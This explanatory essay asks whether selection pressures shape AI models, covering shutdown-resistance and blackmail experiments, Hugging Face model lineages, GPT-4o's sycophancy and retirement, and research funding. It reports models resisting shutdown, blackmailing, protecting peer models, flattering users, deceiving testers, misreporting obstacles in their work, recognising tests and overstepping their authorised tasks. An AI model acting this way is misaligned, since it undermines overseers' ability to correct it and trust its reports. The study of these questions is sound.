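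Rewarding a model for finishing tasks should produce much the same behaviour in the maths test, even if the model never thinks about survival. After the warning, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the main task or at least saving its progress. Either a trained habit of finishing things or a fresh calculation that shutdown would get in the way could explain this, and we can't tell which from the written reasoning. Neither requires the model to value its own existence. Training on human ratings may also matter. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models with more of this training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

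Imitation is the best explanation for blackmail by models that had no goal to protect. Drexler calls it the "mimicry channel". Models learn to predict text by people who valued their own lives and sought power, and they can reproduce those patterns when a situation prompts them. Anthropic also traced its blackmail results to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, in a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company added that its post-training at the time had made the problem neither worse nor better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the original tests as fictional ethical dilemmas, a setting where a model might follow a familiar plot.

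Experiments confirm that text can have this effect. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on answers that argued for the model's continued operation, for instance because a shutdown would lose unfinished work. The models then argued for their own preservation in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model clearly pleaded but did not refuse or deceive. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that researchers could change how a model behaved under threat of shutdown by adjusting an internal feature linked to self-preservation. These results make it more plausible that stories about evil AI caused the behaviour of Claude Opus 4, but neither shows that they did.

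On this account, natural selection helps explain the behaviour, but it acted on the ancestors of the people who wrote the text. A disposition acquired this way need not have helped any AI system get copied, and it may be inconsistent. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes cases in which models protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. Hendrycks's argument from kin selection predicts favouritism among AIs, but so does imitation, since human writing often describes people protecting their friends.

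Anthropic's *The persona selection model* treats an assistant as a character that the underlying model learned to simulate from text. Anthropic notes that later training grew substantially during 2025, and is unsure whether this training also gives the model goals of its own. If it does, reward for finishing tasks could come to shape the assistant's behavior more than imitation of the stories the model learned from.

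Some of the results also come from the way the tests were built. In the test behind Hinton's remark, the chatbot had instructions to promote renewable energy at all costs. An email then explained that the company had given up that aim and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. In the maths test, Gemini often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, doing so in 33 per cent of the failures without a warning and 89 per cent of the failures with one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early might reasonably treat that as part of the game.

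Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and found similar weaknesses across the field. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and it probably includes too many striking positive results because those attract more attention. So the evidence for a survival drive is thin, but much of the evidence against one comes from equally artificial tests.

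### Whether the motive matters

Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive and only appear self-interested. He compares their apparent self-interest to the romantic feelings of an AI that declares undying love. He also thinks people use the word "goal" for two different things, the fixed drives of an evolved creature with a lasting self and the narrow, context-dependent targets of an AI system.

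The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has defended talk of drives because it helps predict what AI systems will do. Readers of Boudry's essay objected that an AI can do harm without malice if it is good at pursuing its goals. Whether a blackmailer fears death or is acting out a story makes no difference to the victim. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. His distinction between a fixed drive and a narrow target still matters for prediction, because only the narrow target may disappear when the context changes.

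The comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post contain the most careful version of this dispute. One commenter argued that it hardly matters whether a model has a lasting wish to survive, because a model that works out in each session that being switched off would interfere with its task will resist each time, and the danger is about the same. A defender of the re-test replied that the difference is large if people can set the goal each time, because they can then state that shutdown takes priority. The first commenter doubted that anyone could list every harmful shortcut in advance.

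Another commenter asked whether it would be enough to tell the model that its real goal is to obey the user's intent. The defender thought not, because in such an odd situation the model would not know what the user intended. The instruction that worked in the experiments mentioned shutdown explicitly.

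## How released models are kept, copied and withdrawn

Selection requires a population, so a model's reaction to a shutdown notice cannot show whether selection acts on AI models. The largest population that outsiders can study is on Hugging Face, where developers publish models for other people to download and adapt. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used records of 1.86 million models from the site to draw family trees in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

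### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers mostly adapt a published model in one of four ways. Fine-tuning trains it further on new examples. An adapter adds a small set of weights. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. A merge combines two or more models. The new model's page can carry a tag that names its parent. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees of models, so the trees leave out any relationship that nobody recorded.

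One of the trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants. IBM's model had 18 children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, but one started a large branch, and the tree now spans five generations.

Released models vary, and some have many more descendants than others, but most lineages are short. Of the 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent, only 40,922 (21 per cent) had a recorded grandparent and 10,965 (6 per cent) had a great-grandparent, though the deepest families had nearly 40 generations. Downloads are also concentrated near the start of the family trees. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face went to models that developers had derived in two or more rounds. Most of these families have so far had few generations in which cumulative selection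 could act.

Laufer and colleagues looked for heredity by comparing the models' metadata, short records of details such as licence, languages and task, which they treated as each model's DNA. Two records counted as similar if they shared many terms, especially rare ones. Models from the same family were considerably more alike than random pairs, and models resembled their parents more than their grandparents. Other measures of similarity gave broadly the same results, as did a comparison of model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models.

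However, sibling models resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child independently changes one of them at random. Each child still shares nine traits with its parent, but two siblings usually share only eight. If every child instead changes the same three traits in the same way, it shares seven with its parent and all ten with its siblings. Laufer and colleagues conclude that models change quickly between generations, and mostly in particular directions.

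Some of this similarity may come from software. About 30 per cent of derived models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", and two developers who use the same fine-tuning tool may get the same tags without choosing them.

The records also cover only labels, such as a model's licence, language and task, and not its behaviour. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so much of the parent's behaviour probably carries over. But a developer could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests without changing any of these labels. The study therefore gives good evidence that labels are heritable, but it did not measure how heritable dispositions are, which matters most for Hendrycks's argument.

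### Traits that changed in one direction

Licences changed in about 15 per cent of the parent-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined. They could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that fitted 84 per cent of these changes, whereas random changes would fit any order only about half the time. Licences generally changed from restrictive commercial ones to permissive ones, or to "copyleft" licences, which require adapted versions to stay open. For example, models under the Gemma licence, which forbids certain uses, most often had children under the Apache or MIT licences, which do not. Some of these changes may break the terms of the original licence.

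Other traits changed in consistent directions. Base models often support many languages, while their descendants tend to list only one or a few, usually including English. Descendants' model cards were about half as long as their parents'. The task changed between parent and child in 23 per cent of pairs, and 95 per cent of those changes followed a single order, roughly from extracting features of text or sound, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning.

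Laufer and colleagues suggest that environmental pressures, such as a large market for English-language products, cause these trends. But a trend from parent to child is not alone evidence of selection. In the Price equation, such a trend belongs to the term for offspring that differ from their parents. Suppose 50 models have a restrictive licence and 50 have a permissive one. Each has two children, and 15 per cent of the restrictive models' children switch to a permissive licence. The permissive share rises from 50 to 57.5 per cent, although the licence had no effect on how many children a model had.

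To detect selection, researchers would have to check whether models with a given trait leave more descendants than otherwise similar models without it. Laufer and colleagues did not test this, but they report that models with a DOI, a permanent identifier used in citations, had 29 times as many downloads as the rest. An identifier may make a model easier to find and trust, though developers may also be more likely to register models that are already popular.

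The result would depend on how one measured fitness. The model with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, while the most downloaded was a small model that detects explicit images. Licence trends also depend on the measure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models under fully open licences were losing their share of downloads, mainly to models whose licences restrict use. So developers may loosen licences when they adapt models, even as users increasingly download restricted ones. Both can happen because a few very popular base models can get more downloads than thousands of little-used descendants.

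### A statistical likeness to genomes

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) compares changes to AI designs with genetic mutations. Biologists can estimate what share of mutations help an organism, harm it or make no difference, and how large the effects are. Spiro looked for a similar distribution in 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In these experiments, researchers remove or change one part of a model and measure how well the model then performs.

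Removing a whole component, which researchers did in 568 of the experiments, harmed performance in 68 per cent of cases, made little difference in 19 per cent and improved performance in 13 per cent. The distribution was lopsided towards harm, with more extreme effects than a bell curve would produce, as in many organisms. Only 1 to 6 per cent of mutations were beneficial in the organisms Spiro used for comparison. The paper concludes that evolution has the same statistical structure in AI and in organisms, and that AI's higher share of beneficial changes reflects the advantage of directed search over blind search.

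The numbers match less closely than this suggests. One parameter describes the shape of the harmful part of the distribution. Spiro puts it at 0.65 for AI and says this lies within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is slightly above that range. The fruit fly's distribution is the closest match in overall shape, but only after Spiro rescales both distributions to the same average and spread. The share of harmful changes differs, at 52 per cent for the fly and 68 per cent for AI. Spiro had no measurements of individual fly mutations, so the fly's curve is an artificial sample generated from published summary figures. In this comparison, individual measurements were available only for one virus and one bacterial gene.

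The beneficial share depends heavily on how Spiro collected the data. Spiro selected 140 experiments by hand, all of which removed a component, and none improved performance. The language model Claude extracted the other 795 from papers, and about 15 per cent of those improved performance. It follows that about 17 per cent of the removals Claude found were beneficial, compared with none of those selected by hand. This difference is larger than the one between AI and biology that the paper tries to explain. Spiro considers the automated sample less biased.

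Another, simpler reason most removals do harm is that researchers often publish ablations to show that each part of a new design is useful, and they have usually dropped the useless parts already. Removing components from an airliner would also mostly make it worse. Spiro discusses this example and cites tests of deliberately damaged software, which had similarly lopsided effects. The paper concedes that the similarity in shape might come only from building things out of parts.

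Spiro therefore relies on this likeness combined with two others. First, the number of named AI architectures grew along an S-curve, reaching 125 by 2024 and heading for about 142. But new technologies often spread along S-curves, and Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in the ten largest families on Hugging Face. Second, separate research groups invented each of 14 features three to five times, much as eyes evolved repeatedly in animals. However, researchers read one another's papers, so these inventions may not have been independent, and Spiro calls the counts upper bounds.

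Even a perfect match would reveal little about natural selection. "Fitness" in this study means a score on a test, not the number of copies a design leaves. And Spiro attributes the patterns to the fitness landscape, whatever search method explores it. If so, blind selection, breeding and engineering would all produce them, and we could not tell from finding them in AI which of these had happened.

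### Consumers compared with mates

Neither study follows the decisions that determine whether a model stays in use. The economist Tyler Cowen considers how customers influence those decisions in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 post on Marginal Revolution. If a customer likes one of OpenAI's models, the company earns more, produces more of what sold well and has a better chance of selling that customer the next version. In this sense the customer helps the model to reproduce. Cowen expects such choices to favour both usefulness and sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.

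Cowen concludes that the selection pressures on AI models are "relatively benign", because a model "reproduces" if it makes its customers happy. In biology, a preference can survive even though it harms the people who have it. Some women may prefer "cads", men who sleep around, although such men are bad for them. The women's sons may sleep around too and have many children, which spreads the women's genes and the preference with them. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI.

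His main exception is military buyers, who will pay for models that are good at killing. But armies also value obedience highly, so he thinks the danger would come from the people giving the orders rather than the models' own tendencies. He suggests a larger consumer market might be a useful counterweight.

The comparison with cads rules out only one way a harmful preference can last. People also keep buying things they enjoy that are bad for them, and sycophancy, which Cowen himself expects, could spread for that reason. Customers can also be happy with a product that harms other people.

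### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI's GPT-4o, long a popular model in ChatGPT, is an example of user selection. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model so agreeable that it endorsed harmful statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had gone back to an earlier version. According to a copy of the statement on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, and had focused too much on short-term feedback for this update. The company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

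Ratings can change a model through training, as the preferences of simulated readers did in El and Zou's experiment. The withdrawal was a different process, in which OpenAI selected between two versions. If the company had relied only on immediate ratings, it might well have kept the flattering version.

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but soon restored it after users objected. OpenAI (2026) attributes the decision to feedback from some paying subscribers, who wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred some of GPT-4o's qualities. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* describes renewed protests under the label #keep4o, but the company went ahead.

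By then, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and most use had moved to GPT-5.2, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. For a service with 100 million daily users, 0.1 per cent would be 100,000 people, enough for a loud protest but perhaps too few to justify maintaining a model. The first protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months.

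Usage figures reflect how prominently a company offers a model as well as how much people like it. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would retire two other models, o3 and GPT-4.5, it cited their "limited usage". But as OpenAI's *Model release notes* explain, only paying users could reach these models, and only through their settings. Users choose among the models a company offers, and many will use the default.

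The GPT-4o protests weaken Cowen's reassurance a little. People who had become used to the model campaigned to keep it, so the model may have helped create the preference that kept it in service. A design with this effect could outlast its rivals without a survival drive, even if it were worse for its users. Here, though, the preference mainly delayed a retirement, and it is unclear whether it gave GPT-4o more descendants.

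When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also said it was working on "further improvements to personality and creativity" in ChatGPT. If it copies the qualities people liked in GPT-4o into later models, those qualities will spread after GPT-4o has been removed from ChatGPT.

Some customers could still use GPT-4o after its retirement from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. The January announcement did not change the API, the service through which developers build models into their own products. A company can also bring a model back for as long as it keeps the weights, as the events of August 2025 showed.

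### GPT-6.1 Astra and the models that followed

Developers also reject models before users can choose them. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

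This is direct evidence that deception can prevent a model from being released, as the comparison with domestication suggests. But it is only one case, and it involved deception that the tests detected.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had also improved by showing less "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that avoided unsafe or unauthorised actions. Persistence and overstepping may therefore be correlated traits. If they are, customers who want agents that finish hard jobs will create pressure towards overstepping, even though nobody wants it for its own sake.

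Rejecting a finished model does not necessarily end its lineage, because the developer can keep the base model it was made from. The first and largest stage of training produces the base model, which learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and behave in particular ways, and they can make many finished models from the same base. Rejecting one of these is like removing an aggressive puppy from a kennel while continuing to breed from its parents. A new attempt from the same base might avoid a fault that came from the later training, but later models could inherit a fault that came from the base.

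A company that rejects a model also keeps the methods used to train it, and those methods can produce the same fault again. Suppose a company's methods give 30 per cent of its new models some fault, and its tests catch the fault nine times out of ten. If it releases every model that passes, about 4 per cent of its released models will have the fault. After ten releases, the chance that at least one has the fault is about one in three. Rejecting faulty models keeps most of them away from users but does not lower the 30 per cent. If the company changed its methods so that only 3 per cent of new models had the fault, the chance over ten releases would fall to about 3 per cent.

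OpenAI continued the Astra line with GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the company had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The article does not report whether GPT-6.2 came from the same base model as GPT-6.1.

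The new model has a fault similar to one that counted against the rejected model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model acts on people's intentions) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) apparently concerns this fault. The two models could have similar faults because they share a base, because different bases were given similar training, or because the tendency is common to many models that report on their own work.

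OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests, which could help a badly behaved model to pass them. More capable models may simply be better at this. The finding does not show that rejecting GPT-6.1 caused the change, because a single rejection is far too little selection to produce a new ability.

OpenAI controls the weights of its Astra models, so it could end the line by discarding the base models and changing the methods behind them. A developer who releases a model on Hugging Face cannot do this once other people have downloaded it.

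## How research funding selects which AI gets built

Money largely determines whether the staff, code and training methods behind a discarded model go on to produce more models. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* starts from a similar observation, that applications which win development resources grow while others die. Competition for money does sort AI research in this way, but it acts directly on research programmes and only indirectly on AI systems.

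### How research programmes multiply and shrink

Research programmes differ in the designs they pursue. In the 1950s researchers wrote logical rules for computers to follow, in the 1980s they built expert systems that stored the knowledge of human specialists, and today most train neural networks. A programme's methods spread through its former students, staff who change jobs and other people who reuse its code. A programme with more money has more of all three.

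Suppose a field divides its money equally between designs A and B. Programmes that use A impress funders and grow by 20% each round, while those that use B shrink by 20%. After five rounds, A has about 2.5 times its original funding and B has a third, so A holds 88% of the total. If each round is a three-year grant, this takes 15 years. The sorting is fast, but it creates no new designs, since both existed at the start. Any improvements to A during those years came from the researchers.

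Popularity can speed up the selection of one design over others. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, explain that one design often takes over a market because people develop tools, skills and equipment for the leading design, which makes it even more attractive. For example, early military demand locked nuclear power into light-water reactors, which were less suitable for civilian use.

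In an extreme case, a design's funding might be multiplied each round by a factor proportional to its current share. If design A starts with 60 per cent of the funding and design B with 40, the ratio between them squares each round, going from 1.5 to 2.25, then 5.1, then 25.6. After three rounds A has 96 per cent of the funding, even if the two designs are equally good.

Biological evolution usually has far more rounds of selection than AI research, which has had fewer than 25 since the 1950s at three years per round. Funders also have foresight, so they can support a design that has produced little so far because they expect it to do better. Rivals copy one another too. Google researchers developed the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, in 2017, and other companies soon adopted it, so the design has spread much further than Google's own programmes.

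Chance also matters more because there are so few programmes. Spiro counts only about 20 major research groups as independent lineages. If half of 20 groups use a design, and each group in the next round copies a random group from the last, the design's share will reach 60 per cent or more about one time in four. For the 100 projects in the earlier example, the chance was about one in 35.

### When funders reward output

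Competition for funding favours whatever funders measure. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) apply Darwin's three conditions for natural selection to research methods. Methods vary, students learn them from their supervisors, and researchers whose methods lead to more publications are more likely to get jobs and train students. Journals prefer positive results, so methods that produce many of them should spread, even if those results are often wrong.

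They test this reasoning with a simulation of 100 laboratories. Each lab has a power W, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Effort determines the chance h that a lab starts a study in a given step. Effort and power together determine α, the chance that it finds an effect that does not exist:

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Labs that put in more effort run fewer studies but also get fewer false positives. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and labs can publish a new finding only if it is positive. The table applies these formulas to two labs that both have a power of 0.8.

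| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 75 | 15 |
| Chance of starting a study in each step | 62.5% | 76.5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Findings published per 100 steps | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of those findings that are false | 36% | 69% |

The careless lab publishes about two and a half times as much as the careful one. In the simulation, older labs close and new ones copy the methods of productive labs, with occasional small changes. Over many generations, effort falls and false findings become more common, even though no lab cheats or tries to publish more.

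In Smaldino and McElreath's model, having labs repeat one another's studies slowed this decline in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were repeats. Labs could publish every repeat study, and a lab lost 100 times the value of a finding if another lab failed to confirm it. These penalties could make careful labs more successful on average, but a few careless labs escaped detection and had the longest publication records. New labs copied the most successful ones, so careless methods continued to spread.

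Each run of the simulation lasted a million steps and a lab typically lasted about 100, so this process had about 10,000 generations to work. If real labs lasted 30 years each, there would be only two generations in 60 years. But researchers can copy successful rivals without waiting for a new generation of labs, so real methods could change faster than this comparison implies.

Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite decades of advice to use larger samples. The result fits their explanation, but their simulation predicts that methods get worse, and the reviews show only that they failed to improve.

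Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, reach a more hopeful result by changing one assumption, so that effort also helps a lab choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. In their model, the share of hypotheses that are true is 1 per cent at minimum effort and about 23 per cent at an effort of 10, and it approaches 25 per cent as effort rises further. A careful lab wastes fewer studies on false hypotheses, so cutting corners can reduce its output.

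High effort can then last, although a population that starts with very little effort stays careless. Giving every lab good hypotheses regardless of effort does not have the same effect, because careful labs then gain no advantage.

In AI research, the measure of success is often a benchmark score. A group can raise its score by building a better system or, with less effort, by training on questions that closely resemble the test. If funders cannot tell the difference, groups that take the easier route will tend to grow. Eicher found a similar problem in a simulation where test scores determined which models reproduced. Smaldino and McElreath's model concerns research methods, though, and does not imply that a carelessly built system would have survival as a goal.

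### The survival of neural networks

The history of neural networks offers a test of how much funding determines which AI designs last. AI research has gone through several "AI winters", when investors withdrew because the technology had fallen short of expectations, according to an article on the website of UAEH, a Mexican university. The best known began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. If funding alone decided which designs lasted, the best-funded approaches should have survived these periods and the neglected ones should have disappeared.

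From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most mainstream AI research used symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit statements and rules. Neural networks received much less attention. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradients used to train a neural network, in 1963, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with a type of network suited to images. Yet deep neural networks (those with many layers) took about three decades to win wide acceptance.

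Hooker attributes much of this delay to hardware. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying big grids of numbers, which was slow on the ordinary processors of the time because they had to move data to and from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, can do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

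Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Much of the money that helped neural networks succeed came from people who bought video games. Funders of AI research had not planned this, and the money was not a response to anything neural networks had done.

Some favoured projects also failed despite early funding. The company Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, a specialised computer, in 1985, but went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the American military research agency, ran out. Hooker lists the Connection Machine among several machines of the period whose designers favoured the programming languages of symbolic AI, which suited neural networks poorly.

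Lack of money and suitable hardware therefore seems to have delayed neural networks without eliminating them. Unlike an extinct species, a published idea that gets hardly any funding can come back, because somebody can read about it 30 years later or invent it again. But we know about neural networks because they eventually succeeded. Other good ideas may have disappeared during the same years without anyone learning what they could do. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

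Hardware probably favours established ideas even more now than it did then. Hooker reports that developing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years. A chip makes money only if people use it for more than three years, so manufacturers design for methods that already have many users. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that most AI researchers use. A funder who compared capsule networks with standard designs on those chips might conclude that capsule networks were a worse idea.

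Publicity can also attract money. In the decades when few funders supported specialised computers, companies still funded them for chess because they wanted the prestige of beating a human champion.

### Who pays for AI research

Companies now control most of the resources for building large AI systems. In a *Science* article presented in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argue that industry increasingly dominates computing power, data and skilled researchers. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent by 2021. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) also reports that industry carries out almost all the training runs that need the most computing power. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out".

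Companies also attract people who would otherwise have continued university research programmes. About 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70 per cent did by 2020. If all of a university group's students join companies, they take its methods with them but start no new university groups. Companies then develop those methods wherever they find them useful.

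In 2021 companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI, while American government agencies other than defence allocated $1.5 billion. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap in research funding, because the company figure covers the whole world and probably includes much besides research, while the government figure covers only part of one government. Both predate ChatGPT, and companies have greatly increased their spending since.

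Company funding looks much less dominant in published papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures are minimums, because some papers may not acknowledge the company funding they received. By a different count, 38 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author from industry.

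Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers between 2018 and 2022. Public funders therefore still influence much of AI research, though they have little influence over the largest models.

If a citation is a sign that other researchers have taken up a paper's ideas, ideas from company-funded papers are taken up more often. In the same period, 12 per cent of these papers became highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with none. The money may not have caused this, because companies can choose to fund researchers who are already successful. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that company-funded papers increasingly cite one another, which could help their methods spread within a fairly closed group.

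Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* warns that concentrating advanced models in a few companies could reduce competition in research. Fewer independent programmes would mean fewer designs to choose from. The remaining companies could still compete intensely while building very similar systems.

### Whether the field has become narrower

Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of this in the summaries of AI papers on a large site where researchers post their work before journals review it. They used a program to sort the words into topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were. By most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The boom in deep learning (neural networks with many layers) therefore seems to have widened the field at first.

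Their data end in August 2020, and about 60 per cent of the AI papers appeared after 2018. In a field growing this quickly, a topic can lose share even while more people work on it than ever before.

In equal-sized samples from after 2015, papers that involved companies were less diverse than the rest by every measure. The difference was less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each published. Companies were significantly narrower in only five of the 18 versions of this comparison, going by the paper's t-values, which measure the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organisations, but so were MIT and Stanford. Concentrating on popular topics may have as much to do with being at the top of the field as with being a company.

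More recent work suggests that computer science has continued to converge. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much papers differ in their terminology. Computer science papers have grown more alike as researchers concentrate on deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics papers have remained about as diverse as before. Papers in the health and life sciences also seemed to converge after 2022, but removing 105 stock phrases eliminated much of this change. Similar terminology can therefore reflect a shared writing style rather than a shared subject.

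*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found a related pattern among scientists who use AI as a tool. In most fields, the five most common topics had a share about 20 percentage points higher among AI-based papers than among other papers. This shows where scientists apply AI rather than which AI systems developers build.

None of these studies shows that funding caused the convergence. A method that works well attracts both money and researchers, so the two would rise together even if the money itself drew no researchers. A better test would compare similar programmes after some had gained or lost funding for reasons unrelated to their results.

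### Capabilities, safety work and goals

The best-supported effect of research funding is on which capabilities developers build. Klinger and colleagues found that companies specialise in subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and improving performance on graphics chips. Universities work relatively more on medical scans, epidemics and the ethical and legal consequences of AI. A better recommendation system earns money for the company that builds it, whereas many of the benefits of research on epidemics go to people who will never pay for it.

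Companies do relatively little research on ethics, but they do more than their share on adversarial attacks, in which somebody alters an input slightly to fool a model. They have a commercial reason to study these attacks, because a company loses money if people can easily trick its spam filter. Competition can therefore lead companies to do safety work that protects their products while neglecting work on harm to other people.

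Funders can also influence what researchers say about risks. Klinger and colleagues cite Google's opposition to a paper about the dangers of large language models, a dispute that ended with the departure of two of the company's leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier work which found that 59 per cent of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Much of the criticism therefore comes from people whose careers have depended partly on the companies they discuss, although such ties do not show that a paper is biased.

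Safety funding can grow while its share of the total shrinks. Suppose safety research gets 5 per cent of a field's money and grows by 20 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 50 per cent. After five years, safety research has two and a half times as much money, but its share has fallen to 1.7 per cent. The smaller share matters if the amount of safety work needed grows with the number and power of AI systems. The line between safety and other work is also uncertain, since work that makes a model follow instructions better may count as both safety research and product development.

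Funding has its least direct effect on the goals that systems acquire. Demand for persistent agents could encourage overstepping the limits of a task, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, but the links from funding to persistence and from persistence to overstepping can both be weak. If each link is a correlation of 0.5 and nothing else connects funding with overstepping, the correlation between funding and overstepping is only 0.25. The developer can also weaken the second link by training the model to stop at those limits.

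A survival drive that arose from training or design would attract funding only if it improved the demonstrations, test scores and sales that funders see, or helped the system influence funders directly. It could also spread by accident if a successful company used a training method that produced it.

AI systems may gain some influence over this process even if they have no goals. Spiro describes human researchers as the environment that selects AI designs, and suggests that researchers who rely on AI assistants might come to favour the designs those assistants can evaluate most easily. This is speculation, but funders could overlook such feedback because people would still approve every decision.

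### Making safety pay

Funders can support work that the market neglects. After leaving Google, Gebru founded an independent research institute with money from charitable foundations. Her move shows that researchers who lose their place in one programme can start another if they find a funder with different priorities. Public funders can also give universities computing power, as Canada does through a national network. Such programmes can be useful by testing the models that companies sell, even if they don't build the largest models themselves.

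In 2018 Gebru, then at Microsoft, and the academic Joy Buolamwini documented racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition systems. Customers need some way to tell which systems are fairer before they can favour them, and tests of this kind can provide it. But an audit requires access to the product, and university researchers who cannot study a company's models, or afford to build comparable ones, can contribute much less.

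Whether competition rewards safety also depends on what failures cost the companies responsible. Suppose careless companies grow 1.2-fold each round, while careful ones grow only 1.15-fold because they spend money on safety. About once in 20 rounds, a careless company has a serious failure that halves its size. Its long-run growth is then

1.2 × 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 1.16

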